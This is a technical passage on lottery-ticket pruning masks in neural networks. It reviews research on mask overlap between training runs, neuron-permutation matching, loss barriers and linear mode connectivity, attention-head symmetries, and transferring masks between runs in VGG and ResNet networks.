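Grosse and Backes' first set of runs may not have started from the recorded weights. This is only a guess from the numbers, but it would explain a pattern in their correlations. In those runs, the final values of the kept weights had almost no rank correlation with their initial values. With randomness partly fixed, the correlation was above 0.65 in every layer of the Fashion-MNIST network. Fixing random choices should make runs more similar to each other, but there is no obvious reason why it should keep a run's final weights closer to its own initial weights.

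Other comparisons of networks that started from the same weights found more overlap. In *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (2020), Paganini and Forde trained copies of one network on different image datasets and pruned each copy. At about 99% sparsity, LeNet masks shared 6–10% of their weights, compared with roughly 1% for uniformly random masks. Part of this excess may arise because the pruning used one threshold for the whole network, which can leave some layers denser than others. About 700 of LeNet's 60,000 weights survived. If 200 of those were in the two convolutional layers, which have 918 weights in total, random masks with the same layer densities would share about 7% of their weights, or have a Jaccard overlap of about 3.6%.

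*One Loop, Two Gains* compared masks found using six methods of choosing which training images to label. At 95% sparsity, their Jaccard overlap was roughly ten times the 0.026 expected by chance. However, the runs all started from the same pretrained model and the same first mask, so the result does not show how much masks from independent runs overlap.

### Whether the masks are reorderings of one another

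Grosse and Backes argued that their tickets were not the same network with its neurons reordered. Reordering neurons doesn't change a network's outputs, and they found no two tickets with identical outputs.

This test rules out only exact equivalence. Two runs could learn nearly the same neurons in a different order, but slightly different weights would make their outputs differ a little. Even two masks that are perfect reorderings of each other could fail the test, because each run trains its own weights.

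Positional overlap also cannot establish whether two masks select equivalent subnetworks. The two-neuron networks described earlier compute the same function, but they share only two of their four kept weights, or 50%, which is less than the 67% expected by chance at their density. In a large network, randomly reordering the neurons on both sides of a layer reduces the expected overlap with the original mask to the chance level. The first layer of a fully connected network can be an exception, because its inputs keep their positions in every run.

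A better test matches the two networks' neurons before comparing their masks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that a reordering of neurons computed from two trained dense networks also aligns their pruned versions. This suggests an approximate correspondence between the pruned networks that comparing outputs would miss.

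Matching does not always reveal a common structure, though. In *Topological Insights into Sparse Neural Networks*, Liu, Van der Lee and colleagues (2020) matched networks one layer at a time, pairing neurons to minimise the total difference between the sets of inputs connected to them. Even after this matching, they found many very different sparse networks that performed well. Their networks began with random sparse connections and replaced some of the weakest with random new ones after every epoch, so some of the differences may be left over from those random choices. Fixing each layer's matching before moving to the next can also miss a better overall match. The result therefore does not carry over directly to masks from magnitude pruning.

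### Different pruning methods and intersection tickets

A single network can also contain several usable masks. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, used different methods to prune copies of LeNet that shared a seed. Some methods removed individual weights (unstructured pruning), and others removed whole channels or neurons (structured pruning). The masks diverged as pruning continued, until some had little or no overlap. Even with the same method, continuing from the trained weights instead of rewinding them produced a different mask.

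They concluded that winning tickets are not unique. Their accuracy figures support this only in part, because the methods with the most different masks did not always perform equally well. After ten rounds on handwritten digits, unstructured magnitude pruning had 96.5% accuracy, while two structured methods had about 82%. A hybrid method reached 96.9%, but it treated the fully connected layers, which contain most of LeNet's weights, the same way unstructured pruning did. The methods also did not all end at the same sparsity.

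In their second paper, Paganini and Forde used the overlap between masks to build new tickets. They trained copies of a network with the same initial weights on five image datasets, pruned each copy for two rounds, and kept only the weights in all five masks. For LeNet, each mask kept 64.1% of the weights, and the intersection kept about 15%. The intersection of five random masks of that density would keep 0.641⁵, or about 11%.

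The intersection tickets reached accuracy comparable to that of ordinary tickets of similar sparsity, except for some failures on photographs of house numbers. The five copies can run in parallel, which avoids the wait for seven further rounds but does not reduce total computation. Paganini and Forde interpret the shared weights as a core that several tasks need. However, the intersection is only slightly larger than expected by chance, and their comparison with a random subnetwork does not isolate the effect of layer densities, so intersecting five random masks with the same layer densities would be a useful control.

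Intersection tickets also depend on the shared starting weights, which the researchers restored before retraining. Intersecting masks from independent runs would leave a nearly random selection of positions unless the experimenter first matched the neurons.

### Overlap and usefulness in a new run

Chance-level overlap means that the positions pruning keeps in one run can't be reused to predict which weights it will keep in an independent run, at least not without matching the neurons. But a mask is not arbitrary within its own run. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) reports that magnitude masks align far better than chance with the directions in which the same network's loss curves most sharply.

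A mask can be useful in another run even if it overlaps little with that run's own mask. In one of Adnan and colleagues' experiments, networks with 90% sparse unpermuted masks from another run reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for ordinary tickets. A transplanted mask keeps its layer densities, which accounted for most of the benefit in Kuhn and colleagues' convolutional networks. The new run can also train the remaining connections to serve different functions.

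Networks with highly overlapping masks can still perform differently. When Biswas removed 80% of the weights in every layer, only 38 of the 192 first-layer weights survived. A second version kept all 192 but was otherwise pruned identically, so the two masks had a Jaccard overlap of 97%. After fine-tuning, the first version had a macro-F1 of 0.271 and the second 0.529. Macro-F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the traffic types. Recomputing the statistics in the first version's normalisation layers closed most of the gap without changing any weights.

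To find out whether a mask is reusable, an experimenter therefore has to retrain with it and measure accuracy. Once the neurons have been matched, overlap can help explain the result. The baseline should then be the overlap between random masks matched by the same procedure, because matching can increase their overlap too.

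## Straight-line paths between trained networks

Retraining shows whether a transplanted mask works in a new run, but not why. Part of the explanation is where each run ends in weight space. A mask picks out a slice through one region of good solutions, so it helps to know whether two runs ended in the same region. Researchers test this by measuring the loss along a straight line between the two trained networks' weights.

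### The loss barrier

Let θₐ and θ_b be the weights of two trained networks and L the loss. Each point on the line between them is a weighted average, λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b, with λ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is

B(θₐ, θ_b) = max over λ of { L(λθₐ + (1 − λ)θ_b) − [λL(θₐ) + (1 − λ)L(θ_b)] }.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) credits this definition to Entezari and colleagues. The term in square brackets is the linear interpolation between the losses at the two endpoints, and the barrier is the most that the loss along the path rises above it. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier is close to zero.

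The two-neuron networks described earlier show that networks can compute the same function and still have a large barrier between them. They differ only in the order of their neurons, and both output 6.2 when both inputs are 1. Halfway between them, each neuron has incoming weights of 1.6 and −1.95 and an outgoing weight of 1.5. Each neuron's weighted inputs add up to −0.35, which ReLU turns into zero, so the averaged network outputs 0. If the correct answer is 6.2 and the loss is the squared error, both endpoints have a loss of 0 and the barrier is 6.2², or about 38. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's removes the barrier.

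Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, give an even simpler case with a single weight θ and the loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)². The loss is zero at −1 and 1 and rises to 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1. For networks with many weights, they approximate the barrier as one eighth of the loss's curvature along the line times the squared distance between the endpoints, assuming the curvature is the same at both endpoints. In the one-weight example, this gives 4 instead of 1 because the curvature changes between the endpoints. For copies of a real image classifier, the approximation came reasonably close to the measured barriers.

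Papers define the barrier slightly differently. Frankle and colleagues subtract the plain average of the two endpoint errors from the peak error, wherever the peak lies on the line. If the endpoints have errors of 20% and 60% and the error changes steadily between them, the position-weighted barrier is zero, but the plain average gives a barrier of 20 points. The two definitions agree when the endpoints are equally good, as they nearly always are in this literature.

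### Copies of one partly trained network

In the paired-copy experiments mentioned earlier, Frankle and colleagues used this measure to test when a run's outcome becomes fixed. They made the copies after *k* steps of training, trained both to the end, and measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between them, averaging over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they called the network stable at step *k*.

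When they copied the larger networks at the start, the error halfway between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. All of these networks became stable later:

| Network and data | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
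| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Copies made later in training have less time to diverge, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, restarting the learning-rate schedule after copying, and the results did not change.

Singh and colleagues tracked copies of ResNet-20 as they trained. Copies made at the start had a wide stretch of high error between them throughout. Copies made after one or two epochs seemed to descend together at first, but a lower barrier appeared within 10 to 20 epochs and stayed. Copies made after 15 epochs had only a small bump in error between them. Early training therefore mostly determines the region where a run ends.

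### Stability and matching accuracy

Very sparse tickets match the full network's accuracy only once they are stable, as the earlier comparison of rewinding points showed. Lowering the learning rate or warming it up gradually lets tickets succeed from step zero, and in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 it also made those tickets stable.

The link holds only at high sparsity. In ResNet-20, even randomly pruned networks reached full accuracy with more than 80% of the weights left. Between 80% and 13.4%, only networks from iterative magnitude pruning did, and below 13.4% no pruned network did. The corresponding limits for VGG-16 were 16.8% and 1.2%. A network with most of its weights has many good solutions available, so it can reach full accuracy even if training leads its copies to different ones.

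Stability alone is also not enough for full accuracy. Randomly pruned LeNets had almost no barrier between copies but were less accurate than the full network. Tickets trained at the low learning rate were still stable at the latest rewinding points but no longer matched the full network. The best evidence that stability and accuracy are related is that, within a middle range of densities, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy at about the same rewinding step.

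A rewound ticket does not need the dense network to be fully stable, since most of the pruned networks became stable sooner. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) looked for an earlier sign in the dense network by measuring the barrier separately for each training example. Pruning worked better from starting points where more examples had no barrier between the dense copies.

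They also changed the data used in this early phase, before the search for a mask began. Training on a small random subset worked as well as training on the whole dataset for the same number of steps. Training on only the easiest examples gave an equally good starting point in half the steps, while training on the hardest examples gave a worse one. The early phase therefore needs rather little information from the data, but a mask found by rewinding to an early step still depends on the particular weights that this phase produced.

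### What a mask records about its region

Paul and colleagues, in their study of what a winning ticket's mask encodes, use the loss barrier to define the region of good solutions that a mask's slice has to pass through. A set of weights belongs to this region if its error is no higher than the current solution's, within a small tolerance, and a straight line with no loss barrier connects it to that solution.

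Whether a pruned network returns to this region depends in large part on where its training starts. When Paul and colleagues replaced the change pruning makes to the weights with a random change of the same length, training still ended in the same region, provided the ticket came from a good rewinding point. So a mask does not have to lead training along a particular path, as long as its slice contains good solutions within reach of the early weights.

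A formula in the paper estimates how much of the network one round can remove. Treat the region of good solutions as an ellipsoid in *D* dimensions, with a radius rᵢ along each axis, and let *R* be the distance that pruning moves the weights. A random slice is likely to hit the ellipsoid if its number of dimensions exceeds

d* = D − Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

If every radius equals *r*, the largest fraction that one round can safely remove is r²/(R² + r²). When R, the distance pruning moves the weights, is twice *r*, this fraction is one fifth. The formula was good at predicting when random pruning would fail, even though it treats the slice as random and real regions are much longer in some directions than in others. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted, because the smallest weights tend to lie along directions in which the error changes slowly.

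The same formula may explain why a mask would miss the region of an independent run. If a network's weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the smallest 20% account for about 0.4% of the sum of squared weights, while a random 20% account for 20%. Removing a random fifth therefore moves the network about seven times as far as removing the smallest fifth. Masks from independent runs overlap about as much as random ones, so applying one run's mask to another run's solution should have nearly the same effect as random pruning. The pruning would also no longer favour directions in which the error changes slowly.

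The region that a mask suits can shift even within one run. The matching solutions at intermediate sparsities were all connected to each other, except on ImageNet, where there was a barrier between the earliest and the last. Each round stayed in the region of the round before, but small moves added up over ten rounds. The final mask may therefore suit a region that no straight low-error line joins to the original dense network.

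### Independent runs and neuron reordering

By 2018, researchers had found curved paths of low loss between independently trained image classifiers, but the straight lines between them crossed high barriers. To explain this, Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if two networks are wide enough, meaning their layers have enough neurons, some reordering of the neurons in one network will very probably make the barrier between them small. On this view, most runs of SGD end in one region, which looks like many because the neurons are numbered arbitrarily.

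The conjecture matters for masks because permuted masks, such as those of Adnan and colleagues, depend on a good reordering that an algorithm can find.

*Git Re-Basin* provided some of the best-known support. In it, Ainsworth and colleagues joined independently trained ResNets with no barrier after a matching computation that took seconds to minutes. They could not do this for narrow networks, and they suspected that a full account would need more general relationships between neurons than a one-to-one pairing. The evidence also mostly concerns pairs of networks, with a separate reordering of neurons for each pair. Sharma and colleagues distinguish this from the stronger claim that one reordering can join a network to many others at once.

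### Matching as an assignment problem

A layer with *n* neurons has *n*! possible orderings, far too many to try. Matching algorithms instead score every possible pair of neurons and find the pairing with the best total score. This is the linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in O(*n*³) steps.

Activation matching scores neurons by their behaviour. Both networks process the same examples, and the algorithm computes the correlation Sᵢⱼ between the outputs of neuron *i* in the first network and neuron *j* in the second. It then chooses the reordering π that maximises

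Σᵢ Sᵢ,π(ᵢ).

Weight matching needs no data and compares the weights directly. Ferbach, Goujaud and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, write it one layer at a time. Let W_A and W_B be the two networks' weight matrices in layer ℓ, with one row per neuron, and let Π be a matrix that reorders the rows. The algorithm finds

Π_ℓ = the Π that minimises ‖W_A − Π W_B Π_{ℓ−1}ᵀ‖².

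The term Π_{ℓ−1}ᵀ reorders the incoming connections to match the reordering already chosen for the previous layer. In the two-neuron example, pairing neurons by number gives a total squared distance of 49.3 between their incoming weights, and swapping them gives 0, though real networks never match exactly. Ainsworth and colleagues also proposed a third method, which adjusts the reordering to reduce the loss on the line between the networks.

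A good matching score does not guarantee a low barrier. The matching algorithm always returns the best pairing it can find, even if a neuron has no real counterpart in the other network. The barrier indicates whether the paired neurons are similar enough to average.

### Variance collapse and REPAIR

Averaging can fail even when the matching is good. Suppose the outputs of two paired neurons have the same variance and a correlation of ρ. Their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 75% and the typical size of the signal to 87%. If every layer shrank the signal by this factor, less than a quarter of it would remain after ten layers.

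Jordan and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and called it variance collapse. Their correction, REPAIR, rescales each neuron in the averaged network so that the mean and spread of its inputs lie between those of the paired neurons in the original networks. REPAIR requires some data to measure these quantities but no further training. In many networks, it removed most of the barrier that remained after neuron matching.

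A barrier that disappears after REPAIR was partly a result of averaging, and was not evidence that the neurons had different roles. But REPAIR also changes the network being tested. A low barrier after REPAIR means that the two networks are close once the signals have the right size, which is a weaker result than a low barrier on the plain straight line. A permuted mask doesn't involve averaging two networks, so variance collapse should not affect it directly.

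### The role of width

Narrow networks are hard to connect by reordering their units. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues had to make ResNet-20 about 32 times as wide as usual, and VGG-16 about four times as wide, before matching reduced the barrier enough. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many as the standard one.

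The usual explanation treats a layer's neurons as random draws from some distribution. A wider layer has more draws, so each neuron in one network is more likely to have a similar neuron in the other. Ferbach and colleagues used this idea in a proof for networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough and the training steps are small enough, then with high probability some reordering of one network's neurons makes the interpolated network's output almost equal to the weighted average of the two original outputs.

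The proof assumes that both networks' initial weights come from the same distribution and that both networks train for the same length of time. It also assumes a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Ferbach and colleagues say a weaker condition would do. For deeper networks, they had to assume that the neurons' weights remain independent of each other. The width required depends on how many dimensions the neurons' weights vary in. In *d* dimensions, the number of neurons has to grow by a factor of roughly 2ᵈ to halve the distance between paired neurons, so reordering works best when the learned features are simple.

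Ito and colleagues, however, averaged very wide networks from independent runs without matching any neurons. The barrier still nearly disappeared once they multiplied the averaged network's final scores by a constant, which corrects its confidence without changing its predictions. The table shows the barriers at the midpoint, averaged over three merges, for networks 16 times the usual width, or 32 times for ResNet-20.

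| Network and data | Loss barrier, no matching | Loss barrier, weight matching | Accuracy lost, no matching | Accuracy lost, weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.013 | −0.003 | 0.5 points | none |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.056 | 0.155 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.177 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.173 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

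Weight matching raised the average barrier in three of the four cases, though the results varied a lot between merges. Even a random reordering did little harm.

The networks connected because the active neurons in the two runs rarely had the same positions. These networks were very wide, and most of their neurons were almost inactive. For example, suppose two networks have two neurons each, the first uses only neuron 1, the second uses only neuron 2, and both output *x* for a positive input *x*. If the active neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of 1, averaging the networks halves these weights. Each neuron then contributes *x*/4, for a total of *x*/2. The averaged network runs both originals side by side, and only the size of its output is wrong. With more layers the output shrinks further, which is why the final correction was necessary.

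This kind of connectivity would be bad for unpermuted masks. In the example, a mask that keeps only neuron 1 works perfectly for the first network but reduces the second network's output to zero, even though the straight line between them has no barrier after rescaling. Strong weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, seems necessary for this effect. When Ito and colleagues reduced the decay from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned in VGG-11 and ResNet-20. They tested only fairly simple image datasets, so it's unclear whether large modern models behave the same way.

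### Attention heads need more than reordering

Transformers have symmetries beyond the reordering of neurons. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute scores for how much each token (a piece of text or an image patch) should draw on every other token. A head multiplies tokens by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and its scores depend on these matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix *U*, replacing W_Q with W_Q Uᵀ and W_K with W_K U⁻¹ leaves this product unchanged. The value and output matrices, which determine what information the head passes on, have the same kind of symmetry.

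Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out how this freedom depends on the way a transformer represents token order. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed pattern to each token before attention, which leaves all the symmetries in place. Rotary encodings, common in recent language models, rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *U* must be compatible with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale within pairs of coordinates. For a head with 64 coordinates, this reduces the free numbers in *U* from 4,096 to 64. The freedom in the value and output matrices does not change.

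This affects pruning more seriously than in ordinary layers. Suppose a 2×2 block of W_Q has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so half of it can be pruned without loss. Rotating the two coordinates by 45 degrees, with the matching change to W_K, gives four entries of magnitude about 0.71. The head computes the same scores, but magnitude pruning no longer has a basis for selecting which entries to remove, and no reordering can recover the original zeros. Rotary encodings still permit this rotation if the two coordinates form one of their pairs. Two runs could therefore learn the same attention head but have masks that no neuron matching can align.

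Tran and colleagues dealt with these symmetries in two stages. They first paired the heads of the two networks by solving another assignment problem, comparing the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ, which do not depend on the free choices. They then searched for the best *U* for each pair. In six-layer transformers where only the first attention layer differed, pairing the heads alone left 41% to 96% of the original barrier, and the full method left 7% to 11%.

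Most of these networks did not come from independent training runs. The researchers usually took a trained transformer, gave one part of it new random weights, and retrained only that part while keeping the rest frozen. They reliably found a low-loss line when they retrained one or all of the attention layers this way. When they retrained the whole model from new random weights, they found one only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or three large text datasets, despite trying many head orderings and seeds.

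They describe the failures as occurring mainly in decoder models, the type used to generate text. But the vision transformer that failed on ImageNet is an encoder, so dataset size seems to fit the results better than model type. The failures don't prove that no path exists because, as Tran and colleagues point out, nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of a deep transformer or a general way to show that a given matching is the best possible. Theus and colleagues had found another symmetry in 2025, which rotates the whole space that a transformer's layers use to pass information to each other, though it holds exactly only for one type of normalisation.

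### Two runs with the same mask

Fixing a mask does not necessarily solve the ordering problem, even though it can make every neuron in a layer structurally different. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* tests whether these differences are enough for the same neuron to take the same role in each run, a property the paper calls neuron identifiability. In some of its experiments, pairs of networks with the same fixed random mask but independent random weights were trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The barriers between them were still high, and activation matching reduced them about as well as it did in ordinary networks.

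This happens because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a neuron can often recover what it loses when a mask removes one of them. Two neurons with different masks can then learn the same features with weights of similar size, and the initial weights still determine which neuron learns which feature. A small experiment with artificial data supports this explanation. The data had two independent signals, each copied to between one and ten of the inputs. A shared mask was enough to connect the runs without matching when each signal appeared in a single input, but the barrier was high when each signal had many copies.

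The mask worked much better when the removed positions held large random values, fixed and identical in both runs, instead of zeros. Pairing neurons by their position in the network was then almost as good as the best matching, at least when the fixed values were large enough. The result also depended on the data. In a test with 64 neurons, accuracy at the midpoint between the two networks fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in two dimensions and by 6.1 points when it varied in 32. Ordinary pruning sets the removed weights to zero, so it lacks the fixed values that helped here.

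These masks were random, and a mask from magnitude pruning might constrain neurons more tightly. Evci and colleagues found a barrier after redrawing a pruned network's weights, which suggests that even such a mask does not fix each neuron's role, although they did not match the neurons first. An auditor should therefore not assume that a neuron has the same role in two networks just because both use the same mask.

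### Connectivity and shared mechanisms

Connectivity may indicate whether two networks work in the same way, and some of the best evidence for this comes from fine-tuned language models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues found that text classifiers in separate regions had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. On specially designed test sentences, however, the classifiers in one region behaved as if they largely ignored word order, while those in another relied on simple rules about syntax.

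Lubana and colleagues studied the connection more generally in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023). They called two networks mechanistically similar if their predictions were unaffected by the same changes to the input, such as a change of background. They argued that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a network dependent on a misleading cue from its earlier training.

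They claim only that a barrier implies a difference in mechanism, not the converse. Applying this in practice requires confidence that the networks' neurons have been matched correctly. The neuron-swapped networks at the start of this section have a large barrier between them even though their mechanisms are identical, and the same could happen with transformers if the matching misses a symmetry. Classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model largely avoid this problem because their neurons start in the same order.

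The opposite inference, that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism, is weaker. In the very wide networks that Ito and colleagues studied, the averaged network combines the final scores of the two originals. The standard classification loss is convex in these scores, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. Apart from the correction for confidence, such networks would have no barrier even if one recognised animals by shape and the other by background. This is a prediction from Ito and colleagues' explanation, which they did not test by training networks with deliberately different mechanisms.

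Whether the barrier is low also depends on the data used to measure it. Two networks that rely on different cues can look alike on examples where the cues agree, and differ only on examples where the cues conflict. For questions about masks, a low barrier is most informative when the networks have ordinary width, the matched neurons respond similarly to the same inputs, and the test data includes examples where the cues conflict. Without comparing the matched neurons, the experimenter cannot tell whether the two runs learned the same solution or different solutions that can coexist in one set of weights.

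## Moving a mask after matching the neurons of two runs

Two independent runs may learn corresponding neurons in a different order. Matching those neurons shows where each entry of one run's mask belongs in the other. Two studies permuted masks this way and then retrained the second network. The permuted masks generally beat unpermuted ones. They preserved full accuracy at high sparsity in a large VGG network, but in a ResNet of standard width they usually closed less than half of the gap between an unpermuted mask and an original ticket.

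### Reordering a mask

Suppose runs A and B each have a layer of three neurons that takes its inputs from an earlier layer of three neurons. Each row below lists the three weights into one neuron, ordered by the neuron they come from. Pruning keeps the four largest of the nine weights.

| Neuron | Weights in run A | Mask from run A | Weights in run B | Permuted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 0.1, −0.3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 1.9, −0.2 | 0, 1, 0 |
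| 2 | 0.2, −1.5, 1.1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.2, −0.1, 1.8 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | −0.1, 0.4, 1.8 | 0, 0, 1 | −1.4, 1.2, 0.1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Say a matching algorithm finds that neurons 1, 2 and 3 of this layer in run B correspond to neurons 3, 1 and 2 in run A. In the earlier layer, B's neurons 1, 2 and 3 correspond to A's neurons 2, 3 and 1. To build the first row of the permuted mask, we take the third row of A's mask (0, 0, 1) and read its columns in the order 2, 3, 1, which gives 0, 1, 0. In matrix form, the permuted mask for layer ℓ is

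M′ = P_ℓ M P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ,

where M is A's mask and each row of P_ℓ has a single one, in the column of the matching neuron in A. P_ℓ reorders the rows, and P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ reorders the columns to follow the earlier layer. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order, so the matrices at both ends are identity matrices. In a convolutional layer, the formula moves whole channels and leaves the positions inside each filter alone.

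The permuted mask keeps exactly the four largest weights in run B, while the unpermuted mask keeps only one of them, the 1.8, along with three small weights. Real runs never correspond this neatly.

Reordering a mask's neurons changes neither the density of a layer nor the number of neurons with a given number of connections. So if a permuted mask beats an unpermuted one, layer densities can't be the reason.

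### One matching for a whole training run

Researchers compute the matching from finished networks but apply the mask to weights from early in training. Moving a mask therefore depends on one matching being valid at both times. Sharma and colleagues distinguished three claims about when reordering connects networks, which earlier work had often run together:

- Weak connectivity holds for a set of networks if, for every pair A and B, some reordering of B's neurons removes the loss barrier between them. The reordering can be different for each pair.
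- Simultaneous weak connectivity concerns two sequences of networks, such as the saved stages of two training runs. A single reordering has to remove the barrier between the sequences at every stage.
- Strong connectivity requires one reordering per network, after which all the networks in the set are connected to each other.

Strong connectivity implies weak connectivity, but the reverse is not true. Matching A to B and B to C also pairs A's neurons with C's, but this pairing may be worse than a direct match. With strong connectivity, researchers could store a mask in one standard neuron order and apply it to any run they had put in that order. With only weak connectivity, each pair of runs needs its own matching.

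Sharma and colleagues argue that earlier experiments supported only the weak form. They also point out that the formal conjecture of Entezari and colleagues requires more than strong connectivity, because a single reordering of A must remove the barrier to every other network in the set and to A in its original order. Any two networks would then be joined by two straight low-loss segments that meet at the reordered copy of A, even without matching their neurons. Sharma and colleagues found no direct evidence for this.

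They did find evidence for the simultaneous form. They trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and with different data orders, computed one reordering from the final weights, and applied it to the weights from every earlier stage of training. The error barrier between the finished networks was around 70 percentage points without reordering, while reordering brought it to between 3 and 8 points throughout training. That is still above the 2-point limit Frankle and colleagues used for stability, and Sharma's team describe such networks only as "essentially" connected.

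The researchers also branched new copies from each run after about epoch 5 and trained them with new data orders. These copies stayed in the same two regions as the original pair, and the reordering computed for that pair connected them too. This is encouraging for moving masks, since a pruned network retrained from an early step is also a new branch of its run.

Finding the reordering early is harder. Weight matching could not align the networks using their current weights until about epoch 80 of 150, even though the reordering from the end of training shows that a good one already existed. The algorithm relies on large weights, which emerge during training. Removing a network's smallest weights before matching did little harm, while removing random weights raised the barrier. Since magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, matching mostly uses the same weights that a mask selects.

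### VGG-16 masks that kept full accuracy

Sharma and colleagues next pruned both networks iteratively and compared them at each sparsity. The reordering from the dense networks also aligned the sparse ones, and it did so better than a matching computed from the sparse networks themselves. They then tested whether a mask could move from run A to run B:

1. They pruned run A iteratively, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round and rewinding to epoch 5 of 150.
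2. They trained run B in full from different random weights and matched its neurons to A's.
3. They returned B to its own weights from epoch 5, applied the mask in the matched order, and retrained.

The moved masks reached the unpruned network's accuracy for up to twelve rounds of pruning, which leave about 6.9% of the weights. Unpermuted masks did not reach it at any sparsity. The moved masks also kept full accuracy at higher sparsity than masks made by pruning B's own smallest weights in a single cut, so a mask made by repeated pruning in another run can be better than one made in a single step in the same run.

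Moving the mask from run A reduces the training runs needed for run B from thirteen to two, one for the dense network and one for the pruned network. The saving matters only if someone has already pruned run A iteratively.

It is surprising that unpermuted masks failed so completely. Frankle and colleagues had found that even randomly pruned VGG-16 networks reached full accuracy with more than 16.8% of the weights left, so an unpermuted mask keeping 50% of the weights should have worked. Sharma's team replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, a different way of rescaling signals, which may have made the network more sensitive to pruning. Testing a random mask in the same set-up would have shown whether unpermuted masks were unusually bad or whether this VGG-16 tolerates less pruning in general.

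The evidence for strong connectivity is weaker. Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, aligned two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. The barrier fell as the networks became wider but stayed much higher than after direct matching. The direct and indirect reorderings were also quite different, and extra width did not make them more alike. They conjecture that sufficiently wide networks are strongly connected, but this has not been shown, so a mask moved to a new run through an intermediate network may fit worse than one moved directly.

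### Partial transfer in ResNets

Adnan and colleagues tested permuted masks on more networks and reported larger shortfalls. They used ResNet-20 at four widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They matched neurons by their activations. At each sparsity, they compared the original ticket from run A, run B with the permuted mask, and run B with the unpermuted mask.

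The table gives results for five networks of each type at 90% sparsity, with ResNet-20 at standard width for CIFAR-10 and at four times that width for CIFAR-100. In the last row, each run has a mask found by pruning that run. Combined accuracy is the accuracy of the five networks' pooled predictions, and disagreement is how often the networks predict different classes.

| Mask | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Combined | Disagreement | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Combined | Disagreement |
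|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | 91.15% | 91.43% | 3.5% | 75.35% | 75.99% | 11.7% |
| Permuted | 89.38% | 91.75% | 10.7% | 72.48% | 77.85% | 27.8% |
| Unpermuted | 88.68% | 91.07% | 11.3% | 71.05% | 76.15% | 29.0% |
| Own mask for each run | 91.09% | 93.25% | 9.3% | 74.46% | 79.27% | 25.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the unpermuted mask was 2.47 points less accurate than the ticket, and matching recovered 0.70 points, or 28% of the gap. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 1.43 of 4.30 points, or 33%. In separate runs of the wider network on CIFAR-100, matching recovered between 36% and 55% of the gap, depending on how far the researchers rewound the weights.

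Matching helped more at higher sparsity. In the wider network on CIFAR-100, with weights rewound to epoch 50 of 200, the permuted mask's lead over the unpermuted one grew from 0.9 points at 80% sparsity to 1.9 at 90%, 2.4 at 95% and 3.3 at 97%. A network with few weights left is less able to compensate for a badly placed mask.

It also recovered a larger share of the gap in wider networks, where matching algorithms find closer matches between neurons. The next table gives accuracy for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 at 97% sparsity, with weights again rewound to epoch 50.

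| Width | Original ticket | Permuted mask | Unpermuted mask | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.94% | 52.64% | 49.16% | 45% |
| 4 times | 74.18% | 71.92% | 68.67% | 59% |
| 8 times | 78.74% | 76.57% | 73.26% | 60% |
| 16 times | 81.11% | 79.62% | 76.93% | 64% |

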